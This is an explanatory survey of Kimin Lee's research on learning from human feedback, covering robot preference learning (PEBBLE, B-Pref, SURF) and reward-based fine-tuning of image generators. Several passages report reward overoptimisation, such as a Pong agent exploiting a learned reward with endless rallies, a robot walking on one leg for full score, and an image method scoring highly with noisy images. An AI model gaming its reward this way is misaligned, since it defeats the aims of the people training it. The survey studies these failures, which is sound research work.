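# Kimin Lee's research on learning from human feedback, 2021–2026

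## Who Kimin Lee is and how a machine learns from human judgements

Kimin Lee is an assistant professor at the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI at KAIST, a research university in South Korea. KAIST's *Researcher Page* for Lee lists "RL from Human Feedback" first among the research areas. Most of the work described here concerns how a machine can learn what people want from their judgements of its behaviour. The usual way to direct a learning machine is to write down a score for it to maximise, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a score that captures what they want. Lee has worked on learning from human judgements instead, first in simulated robots, then in image generators, and more recently in language models, including the safety of agents that act through a browser or a phone.

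Lee's first papers, from 2016, were about wireless networks and predicting people's movements, according to the bibliography entry dblp's *Kimin Lee*. By 2017 Lee had moved to machine learning and was writing with Kibok Lee, Honglak Lee and Jinwoo Shin, particularly about detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on ten kinds of animal will still label a photograph of a lorry as one of the ten, often with high confidence, and the aim was to detect such inputs. Lee finished a PhD at KAIST in 2020. The alumni list in ALIN Lab's *Members* then gives a postdoctoral fellowship at UC Berkeley with Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning, followed by Google Research and the professorship. The addresses on Lee's papers roughly date these moves. Lee's address is Berkeley in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, June 2021), Google Research in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*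 (Lee, Liu and colleagues, February 2023), and KAIST in *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, November 2023), which notes that Lee did the work at Google.

### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

Much of this research belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, usually a neural network. The environment then returns a number, the reward, along with a new state. Training adjusts the policy so that the return is as large as possible on average, where the return from step *t* is

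$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

A video game keeps score, and that score can serve as the reward. A robot that cleans a table has no built-in score, so its reward has to be computed from sensor readings, none of which directly measures whether the table is clean. An engineer can write an approximation, such as a reward for every crumb that disappears from the camera's view, but the robot would then score as well by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor as by picking them up. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the table-cleaning robot in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to illustrate that a simple reward often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.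 Better measurement is expensive and only partly solves the problem. Lee and colleagues listed some of the equipment that robotics researchers had resorted to, including accelerometers to detect that a door had opened and thermal cameras to track the pouring of a liquid.

One way around the problem is for a person to demonstrate the task. The agent can then copy the demonstrations or infer from them what reward the person was pursuing. This works when a person can perform the task. It works badly for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one, because hardly anyone can steer such a robot through a backflip. Learning from human judgements only requires people to tell a good backflip from a bad one, which most people can do.

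### The loop of 2017

The obvious version of the idea, in which a person supplies the reward at every step, fails on cost, because a deep reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues, who were at OpenAI and DeepMind, instead had the person's answers train a second network, the reward model, which then scored the agent's behaviour in the person's place. Others had tried this on smaller problems, often with features that a programmer had picked out in advance. The 2017 contribution was to make it work with deep networks, on tasks far more complex than before. Lee's work starts from their loop, whose parts all run at the same time:

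1. The system takes pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and asks a person which clip is better. Each such question is a preference query.
2. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward that the model predicts, and this produces new behaviour to ask about.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the system dropped the pair. The researchers used comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The reward model learned more per question from longer clips but less per frame, and with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what they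 were looking at.

The system chose its questions by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and asking about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation, and how to choose good questions remained an open problem.

### From a choice between clips to a number

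A person's answer is a choice, while the policy needs a number at every step. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Write *S*₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of the first clip, and *S*₂ for the same sum over the second. The model sets the probability that a person prefers the first clip at

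$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2. Then *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*² about 7.4, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. If the totals differed by 2 instead of 1, the probability would be 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

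Training compares this prediction with the person's answer and tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person prefers the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if they prefer the second. In the second case, the correction to the two totals is nearly three times as strong. If the person calls the clips equal, each outcome gets half the weight, and the loss is lowest when the two totals are the same. Over thousands of answers, these corrections raise the reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common.

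The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so 103 against 102 also gives 73%, and the reward model's output has no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled that output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before using it to train the policy. The formula also compares totals for whole clips. A person who prefers a clip does not say which moment made it better, so the model has to learn that from many overlapping examples.

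The formula allows for human mistakes, but only ones that become vanishingly rare as the gap between the clips grows. In practice, people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%. This accounts for inattention but not for a consistent bias. In *B-Pref* (2021), a paper on testing such methods, Lee, Laura Smith, Anca Dragan and Abbeel used the plain formula and acknowledged that an unknown bias or irrationality in the teacher could lead the model to infer the wrong preferences.

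### How well it worked in 2017

Christiano and colleagues first tested the loop on tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the agent and used to score the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers per task brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. They ran the same tests with a scripted teacher, as later papers call it, which is a program that answers each query by picking the clip that earned more of the hidden reward. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. There the humans did clearly better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. These comparisons call for some caution because each human result comes from a single run and one of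 the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks.

Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, the agent improved on most of the seven, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, including progress that didn't raise the score.

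The more telling test was teaching a behaviour for which no reward existed. The researchers used 900 queries to teach a simulated one-legged robot to repeatedly do backflips and land upright, in under an hour.

### When the learned reward goes wrong

A reward model estimates what people want, and it is most accurate on behaviour similar to the behaviour they judged. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, which can include unfamiliar behaviour that it scores wrongly. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training and none afterwards, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence endlessly, and the reward model scored this highly. The general name for such failures is reward overoptimisation, in which the measured reward goes up while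 the result gets worse by the standard people had in mind. Lee and colleagues use the term "reward exploitation" for a related failure, in which the agent finds unintended ways to a high return, whether the reward is learned or hand-written.

The 2017 remedy was to keep asking. As the policy wanders into new behaviour, people judge that too, and the reward model catches up.

Researchers later used the same loop to train language-model assistants. A person compares two written answers to a prompt instead of two clips, the reward model learns to score answers, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model to write answers that score well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lee and colleagues say its success with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, led them to try human feedback on images, and they cite work that includes a 2022 paper by Long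 Ouyang and others.

A language model brings a new worry, because it can already do a great deal before anyone asks for a preference. Training that chases the reward alone can spoil those abilities. The common safeguard is KL regularisation, after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. It subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the tuned model's outputs drift from the original's:

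$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{average of } \ln \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(\text{output})}{p_{\text{original}}(\text{output})}$$

The average is over the tuned model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model would give a certain answer one time in a hundred and the tuned model gives it half the time, the logarithm for that answer is ln 50, about 3.9. With β = 0.1, the answer needs an extra 0.39 of reward to offset the penalty. The penalty limits how far the tuned model can move from the original to exploit a mistake in the reward model, but it doesn't correct the mistake, and it also holds back changes that people would have liked.

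Fan and colleagues applied the same safeguard to diffusion models, the image generators used in Lee's later experiments. In training, a program gradually adds random noise to real pictures until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the network starts from fresh noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by a text prompt. The picture can look excellent and still show three dogs when the prompt was for two. How well a picture fits its prompt is called image-text alignment, which is a much narrower idea than the "alignment" of an AI system with human aims.

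### Old experience and a moving target

The 2017 loop needed little of people's time but many steps in the environment. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learning, in which the algorithm learns only from what the current policy has just done and then discards that experience. Off-policy learning keeps past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly, so it usually needs far fewer steps. They had good reason to avoid it, because every batch of human answers changes the reward model, while each stored step keeps the reward that an older version gave it. An off-policy learner would therefore keep training on outdated rewards. One of the aims of *PEBBLE*, Lee's 2021 method for simulated robots, was to make old experience usable again.

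Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings on human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. Four years later, Lee and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, writing that human feedback was very expensive and that methods of this kind were not yet widely used. The $36 estimate is reasonable for a game like Pong, but it is a poor guide to tasks that need many more answers or that only a specialist can judge. For those tasks, Lee's view looks stronger.

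## Teaching simulated robots with fewer human answers, 2021–2023

The 2017 loop learned on-policy, so the robot had to practise for a very long time, which also meant asking a person many questions. In 2021 Lee and colleagues developed PEBBLE to reduce both the practice and the questions. It reuses the robot's old experience and lets the robot explore alone before anyone answers a question.

### How PEBBLE works

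An untrained policy moves at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give a person very little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 steps without any feedback, during which the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here *s*ₜ is the current state, a list of numbers such as joint positions and speeds, and *s*ₜᵏ is its *k*-th nearest neighbour among all the states in the replay buffer. The robot gets a large reward for reaching a state far from any it has experienced, and a small one for a state in a crowded region. The average reward tracks the entropy of the visited states, which measures how widely they are spread, so the robot learns many different behaviours that the person can then compare.

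After that, PEBBLE repeats a cycle:

1. It chooses questions. The ideal question is the one whose answer would most improve the robot's behaviour, but nobody can compute that in practice. PEBBLE instead draws a large batch of random pairs and keeps those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50–50.
2. It fits the reward model to all the answers so far, with the same Bradley–Terry loss as in 2017. The model is a set of three networks, each with outputs between −1 and 1.
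3. It goes back through the replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new model's score. This is the relabelling step.
4. It trains the policy on the relabelled buffer with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, while the robot gathers more experience.

Relabelling matters because soft actor-critic learns from stored rewards. Alongside the policy, it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward that follows an action. Each stored step moves the critic's estimate towards *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose an early reward model scored a forward lunge 0.8, and later answers lowered the score to −0.3. Without relabelling, the buffer holds similar lunges under both scores, and the critic settles on a value in between that matches neither version of the reward. The error then spreads, because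 *V*(*s*′) is itself an estimate from the critic, and the policy is trained on the critic's estimates. Relabelling rescores the whole buffer with the current reward model, which takes some computation but no extra robot movement or human answers.

### What 1,400 answers bought

Lee and colleagues ran each benchmark task ten times, with a scripted teacher giving the answers. On three locomotion tasks (a running cheetah, a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped), PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method on PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and gave it up to 2,100 answers, but it did worse than PPO trained on the true reward. The right comparison for each method is the same algorithm trained on the true reward, since soft actor-critic might beat PPO whatever the source of the reward.

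In 2017, people took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, 1,400 answers would take one to two hours. PEBBLE again matched the true reward on all six manipulation tasks, in which a simulated arm opens a window or presses a button, but with larger budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 answers. A person would need at least 40 hours to give 50,000 answers at the same pace, so only a program could comfortably supply that many.

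Tests of PEBBLE's separate components on Quadruped-walk, again with 1,400 answers, showed that relabelling alone gave a large improvement and that adding the exploration phase further improved both learning speed and final performance. Asking about uncertain pairs worked better than asking about random ones on this task, but it made no difference on Walker or Cheetah and little on the simpler manipulation tasks. Comparing longer clips also worked better than comparing single steps.

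Human trainers then taught behaviours for which the benchmarks have no reward. The one-legged Hopper learned to backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 for the 2017 backflip, though nobody ran the two under matched conditions. With 200 answers, the Quadruped learned to wave a front leg. Under the benchmark's hand-written reward, the Walker learned to walk on one leg and still got the maximum score. With 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both. A scripted teacher could not have corrected the one-legged walk, because that walk already maximises the reward on which the teacher bases its answers.

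The teachers in these experiments were quite unlike an ordinary person answering hundreds of questions. The human trainers were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted to see, and the scripted teacher in the benchmarks never made a mistake.

### Teachers that make mistakes

Later in 2021, *B-Pref* took up the second of these weaknesses with six simulated teachers. All of them work from a known reward, and all but the perfect one have a single quirk:

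- Oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total reward.
- Stoc chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often picks the worse clip when the totals are close.
- Mistake answers like Oracle but flips one answer in ten.
- Skip refuses to answer when both clips are poor.
- Equal calls two clips equal when their totals are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step back in time counts for 10% less, so in a clip of 50 steps the last ten carry about two thirds of the weight.

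On two locomotion and two manipulation tasks, PEBBLE beat the rebuilt 2017 method in most cases. PEBBLE still performed well with Skip and Equal. On Quadruped, these two teachers were more useful than the perfect one, perhaps because forcing a choice between near-identical clips exaggerates a trivial difference. But both methods often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, the teachers that give wrong answers. A version of the 2017 correction for random answers barely helped when Lee and colleagues tried it with the Mistake teacher on Walker.

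I read this as a serious qualification of the PEBBLE results.

A 10% error rate is a modest assumption for real people, and the headline figure of 1,400 came from a teacher that made no errors.

### Getting more from each answer

Three follow-up papers, all co-authored by Lee, kept the basic loop and each changed one part of it. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) used some of the reward model's own predictions in place of a teacher's answers. The replay buffer holds a practically unlimited supply of clip pairs that nobody has judged. When the model predicts with a probability above 99% (99.9% on some tasks) that one clip in such a pair would be preferred, SURF treats that prediction as an answer and trains on it. SURF also cuts shorter clips at random from each judged pair and keeps the original answer, assuming that a small change in where a clip starts or ends would rarely change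 a person's preference. On the Window Open task, SURF with 400 answers performed as well as training on the true reward, while PEBBLE with 400 did far worse. Park and colleagues compared this with the 2,500 answers used in the original PEBBLE experiment, about six times as many. However, 2,500 was the smallest number tried in those manipulation tests, so PEBBLE may need fewer. The scripted teacher again made no mistakes, so the experiments don't show what happens when wrong answers lead the model to make confident but false predictions and then train on them.

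Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the robot explores. PEBBLE already trains three reward networks, and their method, RUNE, rewards the robot with the networks' average score plus a bonus proportional to how much they disagree. Disagreement suggests that the teacher has said little about that kind of behaviour, so the bonus encourages the robot to try it and produce clips worth asking about. The bonus shrinks as training proceeds. With 500 answers, RUNE raised the average success rate from 80% to 100% on Door Close and from 86% to 99% on Window Close. Each average comes from only five runs, and the 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The direction is consistent across tasks, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

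*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) changed the reward model itself. The usual model scores each step from the current state and action alone, then adds up the scores with equal weight. The new model uses a weighted sum, Σ *w*ₜ*r*ₜ, in which the reward *r*ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step *t* and the weight *w*ₜ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learns both from the answers. The tests used fixed collections of recorded behaviour and 100 to 1,000 real human answers per collection, again from the researchers. On four maze tasks, robots trained with the usual model averaged 20 points, compared with 49 for the new model and 59 for the true reward. On manipulation tasks, the gain over the usual model was only about two points. Hopper also learned a double backflip from 300 answers with the new model but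 not with the usual one, which makes sense because a single frame doesn't show how many times the robot has already turned over.

### Do people add up rewards?

Kim and colleagues also compared their own answers with a scripted teacher's on the same clips and found high disagreement on every task. In the maze, a person could see that the robot was heading the right way, while the scripted teacher only added up rewards. The researchers concluded that benchmarks with scripted teachers can mislead, including the one Lee had helped build.

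Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, had made a more basic objection, that summed reward is the wrong account of what people judge. Imagine a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard formula predicts a coin toss, but almost anyone would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

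$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where *V*\* is the total reward that perfect behaviour would collect from a given state. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the extra distance back.

They also proved that, under the summed model, even unlimited answers are not always enough to identify the right behaviour. Adding two points to every step turns the −1 into +1 without changing any preference between clips of equal length, but a robot that earns a point per step does best by never reaching the goal. Fixing the length of every episode, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this problem.

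To see which account fits real people, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online, who judged clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Regret predicted the answers better and led to better driving. This is stronger evidence about people than anything in the PEBBLE line of papers, because the participants were not the researchers, but the task is far simpler than controlling a robot with many joints. Kim and colleagues replied that the regret method had only worked in simple grid worlds and relied on several assumptions, though they thought combining it with their own model would be worth trying. Regret is also harder to compute, since it requires *V*\* for a reward the system has not yet learned.

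This objection may matter less in practice than it seems to. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by summed reward. The two formulas have the same form, so the network learns each action's shortfall from the best action, as a negative number, and treats it as a reward. In the ideal case, a robot that maximises this reward still behaves optimally, because the best actions score zero and all others score less. However, adding a constant to the rewards could still teach a robot to avoid its goal in tasks that end on arrival.

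### Questions about the wrong behaviour

The other objection is that asking about the pairs of clips on which the reward model is most uncertain, an approach PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE all favour, often does little better than choosing pairs at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the replay buffer, which is full of old behaviour. The most uncertain pairs often show things that the current policy no longer does, so answers about them may improve the reward model overall without helping the robot with its next step. When they ran PEBBLE on a simple navigation task, most of the selected clips lay outside the region that the current policy was visiting.

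Their remedy is to pick pairs at random from the most recent behaviour and draw half of the policy's training data from there too. Combined with a version of SURF's clip-cutting, this beat both PEBBLE and SURF on all six locomotion tasks with the same number of answers, and it needed one reward network instead of three. Drawing even a fifth of the questions from the full buffer made the results worse. The teacher was again a script that made no mistakes, so the comparison doesn't test how the methods handle wrong answers.

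Uncertainty can still be useful. *B-Pref* found that uncertain pairs worked better than random ones on Quadruped when both came from the same store of experience, whereas Hu and colleagues changed the store. The criticism also applies only partly to RUNE, because RUNE sends the robot into uncertain situations, so the questions concern behaviour the robot is actually producing.

Recent work still uses uncertainty but combines it with other signals. Like PEBBLE five years earlier, *UBP2* (2026) starts from a limited budget of human answers. It trains several networks each to predict rewards, the effects of actions and long-term value, and plans movements that score well on expected return and uncertainty combined. It asks the teacher about clips with both high uncertainty and high predicted reward, so less of the teacher's effort goes to behaviour that is merely unfamiliar. In most tasks it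 succeeded earlier than methods that plan without seeking out uncertainty and methods that don't plan.

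## Training image generators on human feedback, 2023–2026

An image generator, like a language model, already has abilities that further training can damage, whereas PEBBLE's robots started with no skills. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available generator, often drew the wrong number of objects or gave them the wrong colour. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee and colleagues tried to correct these mistakes while keeping the pictures natural.

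### Learning from "good" and "bad"

Lee and his colleagues combined 25 kinds of object with colours, backgrounds and numbers from one to six to make about 2,700 prompts, such as "Two green dogs on the table". Stable Diffusion generated 27,528 images from these prompts, and two people labelled each one good or bad according to how well it fitted the prompt, skipping hard cases. The labellers approved about 70% of the images when the prompt specified only a colour, but 34% when it specified only a number.

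The reward model builds on CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, with matching pairs close together. A small network takes CLIP's numbers for an image and a prompt and learns to output 1 for good and 0 for bad. It also has an extra task. For each good image, a program writes false versions of the prompt, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture of a red dog, and the model has to pick out the true one:

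$$P(\text{true prompt}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{image},\, \text{true prompt})/T}}{\sum_j e^{r(\text{image},\, \text{prompt}_j)/T}}$$

Here *r* is the predicted reward, the sum runs over the true and false prompts, and *T* controls how sharply the probability responds to differences in reward. Each human label therefore also provides several examples of mismatches without more labeling. When trained with this task, the reward model matched human ratings about 80% of the time on prompts with unfamiliar objects, and it was more accurate than CLIP's similarity score.

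To fine-tune the generator, Lee and colleagues minimised

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r \ln p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt})\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ln p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt})\big]$$

The first term trains the generator to imitate its own earlier images in proportion to their reward. If three images have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they get 60%, 33% and 7% of the weight. The generator still learns to imitate even the worst image a little, and nothing trains it to avoid that image. The second term continues ordinary training on 625,000 real images from the web, so that the generator keeps producing natural-looking images.

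This second term turned out to be important. The usual measure of realism is FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, for which lower is better:

| Training data | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Plus 16,000 unlabelled images scored by the reward model | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Plus real images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

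Nine raters then compared sets of four images from the original and fine-tuned models on 120 prompts. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven raters thought the fine-tuned model's images fit the prompt better. The paper's headline gain of 47% implies that at least seven preferred the original's images in only about 3%. On image quality, the original was slightly ahead, 15% to 10%. Some of the fine-tuned model's images had garish colours or duplicated objects. The labellers had mainly judged whether an image fitted its prompt, so they could still rate a garish image as good if it showed the right number of objects.

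In the same paper, Lee and colleagues achieved much of this gain without fine-tuning. They had the unmodified model generate 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest reward. These images won on alignment in 46% of comparisons, by the same seven-vote standard, with no loss of quality. When the two methods were compared directly, the fine-tuned model won on alignment, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3% to 20%. Although selection takes four times as much computation per displayed image and doesn't improve the model itself, the reward model looks like the more valuable half of the 2023 method.

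### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reward-weighted training uses a fixed set of images from the original model, so it can only imitate images that model already makes. DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, generates new images from the current model at every update and scores them. This resembles the 2017 loop, except that no person judges the new images. The reward comes from ImageReward, an existing model trained on human comparisons, which is not updated during training.

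To use reinforcement learning, Fan and colleagues treat each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The policy is the diffusion model. The reward is zero until the final picture appears, when ImageReward scores it. A policy gradient then changes the network in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0, z) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \ln p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, z)\Big]$$

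where *z* is the prompt, *x*₀ the finished image and *x*ₜ the image with *t* steps still to go. At each step the network predicts an average next image, and the sampler adds random noise of a fixed size. If the finished picture scores well, the update moves each prediction towards the step that the sampler happened to take. ImageReward can also give negative scores, and these push the predictions away.

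The KL penalty needs more work than in a language model. It depends on how likely each model is to produce the finished image, and computing that would mean adding up every possible path from noise to that image. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the differences at the individual steps is an upper bound:

$$\text{KL}(\text{final images}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\text{step } t)\big]$$

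The right-hand side is easy to compute because both models add the same amount of noise at each step, so the difference between them depends only on the squared distance between their predicted averages. Limiting the sum of these differences also limits how far the final images drift, though it can penalize a model too heavily for reaching similar images by a different path.

In the main experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". They compared DPOK with reward-weighted training, using a KL penalty in both. Reward-weighted training used 20,000 images from the original model, and DPOK generated the same number during training. On average, eight raters preferred DPOK's images for both alignment and quality. On the rabbit prompt, DPOK produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without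 the penalty, but scored well with it on both ImageReward and a separate measure of aesthetic quality. In reward-weighted training, the penalty improved the look of the images but generally lowered their ImageReward score.

Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey bottles, because Four Roses is a brand of bourbon. After training on this prompt with a learned reward, the model drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

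A useful generator has to handle many prompts, and the gains were smaller when the model was trained on many at once. Training on 104 prompts from the MS-CoCo collection raised the average score from 0.22 to 0.55, and training on 183 from DrawBench raised it from 0.13 to 0.58. Aesthetic scores hardly changed. Fan and colleagues measured these gains on the training prompts, so the figures don't show how much the model improved on new ones.

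Kevin Black and colleagues independently developed a similar method, DDPO, at about the same time. They also treated denoising as a series of decisions and found that reinforcement learning beat reward-weighted training. DPOK's analysis of the KL penalty is more distinctive.

### Rival methods and a larger test

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, took this approach from a handful of prompts to 1.5 million. Working mostly at Pinterest, they used reinforcement learning with ImageReward and kept a pre-training loss like the one in Lee's 2023 paper. They also retrained several rival methods on the same prompts:

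- Reward-weighted training, as in Lee's 2023 paper.
- RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes on the highest-scoring images from the latest model.
- ReFL and DRaFT, which calculate how a change in the generator would change the reward and adjust the generator directly. This needs a lot of memory and a reward with a usable gradient, so a simple count of correct objects won't do.

Human raters ranked reinforcement learning first, reward-weighted training second and ReFL fourth out of five methods. ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score on ordinary users' prompts, at 1.29 compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning, but its images often had excessive detail and high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, which may have favoured their own, but the gap between ReFL's score and its human ranking is a clear case of reward overoptimisation. Reward-weighted training,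 the 2023 method, did better than its later reputation might suggest, though it took 33.8 hours to train, compared with 12.1 for reinforcement learning.

All the online methods take time to generate new images. *DiffExp*, by Chae, Choi and colleagues at KAIST and Korea University, tries to make each batch more informative by varying how strongly the prompt steers the image and by randomly emphasising different phrases in the prompt. The aim is similar to that of exploration in the robot work, since a model learns little from a batch in which every image earns about the same reward.

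### A score that compares prompts

Lee's group at KAIST then studied the reward models. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) collected 27,500 images from 550 prompts and had three people judge whether each image fitted its prompt. They then measured how often a reward model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On prompts that specify a number of objects, the rate was 66% for ImageReward and 73% for PickScore, another model trained on human preferences.

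Their remedy, TextNorm, compares an image's score for the real prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, which a language model can write. It uses the formula from the extra task in 2023, but now to calculate the reward itself. Suppose an image scores 2.0 for "two dogs", 1.8 for "three dogs" and 0.5 for "two cats". With *T* = 1, its new reward is *e*² / (*e*² + *e*^1.8 + *e*^0.5), or 0.49. If "three dogs" also scored 0.5, the new reward would be 0.69. An image that fits a wrong prompt almost as well as the right one therefore loses much of its reward.

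TextNorm also averages the new rewards from ImageReward and PickScore, sometimes subtracting a penalty when they disagree. On the number prompts, this raised accuracy to 81%. Over all prompts, comparing prompts raised PickScore's accuracy from 76% to 78%, and combining the two models raised accuracy to 82%, so combining them helped more than the comparison that gives the method its name. Kim and colleagues tuned TextNorm's settings on the same images they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates these figures somewhat.

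Fine-tuning generators was a stronger test of TextNorm. With reward-weighted training, the TextNorm models won about twice as many human comparisons on alignment as the models they competed with, at similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, the alignment gain was larger but image quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect quality fell because their annotators had mainly judged alignment, a weakness that the 2023 labels shared and that the stronger optimiser made more visible.

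Selecting from more images can also cause overoptimisation. When Kim and colleagues picked the best of 16, 64 and 256 images, larger pools sometimes led to worse choices, especially with BLIP-2, a general image-and-text model not trained on human preferences. So the success of picking four from 16 in 2023 doesn't mean that picking from hundreds would work better.

### Throwing away most of the feedback

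By 2024 there was a popular way to do without both the reward model and fresh images. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on stored pairs of images, each with a human preference. Write *E* for the generator's error when it tries to remove noise from an image, and *E*₀ for the original model's error on the same image. The loss for one pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(k\big[(E_0^{\text{win}} - E^{\text{win}}) - (E_0^{\text{lose}} - E^{\text{lose}})\big]\Big)$$

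where σ turns any number into a probability and *k* sets the strength. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with improvement over the original model in place of reward. Training lowers the error on the preferred image relative to the rejected one.

The method is simple but slow on large collections. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 850,000 pairs, many of them differing only in style, so that another person might easily have chosen differently. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, kept just 5,000. Their filter, FiFA, ranks each pair by

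$$\text{reward gap} + \alpha \times \text{prompt quality} + \gamma \ln \lVert c - c^{k} \rVert$$

The reward gap is the difference between the two images' scores under an existing reward model, such as PickScore. A language model rates the prompt for clarity and harmful content. The last term favours variety by measuring the distance from the prompt *c* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, as in PEBBLE's exploration reward.

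Training the larger generator SDXL on the 5,000 pairs took 18.3 GPU hours, compared with 1,760.4 for the full collection. Human raters preferred the model trained on the 5,000 pairs in 54.8% of comparisons and the one trained on the full collection in 37.0%. *Effective Text-to-Image Alignment with Quality Aware Pair Ranking* supports this finding with a different filter. Training on the best 5.33% of pairs also gave better models than training on the full set.

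Filtering also improved safety. Yang and colleagues generated images of women and girls from three prompts, such as "a woman standing", and labelled the harmful ones by hand. Training on all the pairs increased harmful images by at least 30% on each prompt, while training on the filtered set reduced them below the original model's level. The users who supplied the preferences had also written the training prompts, some of which were sexual or violent.

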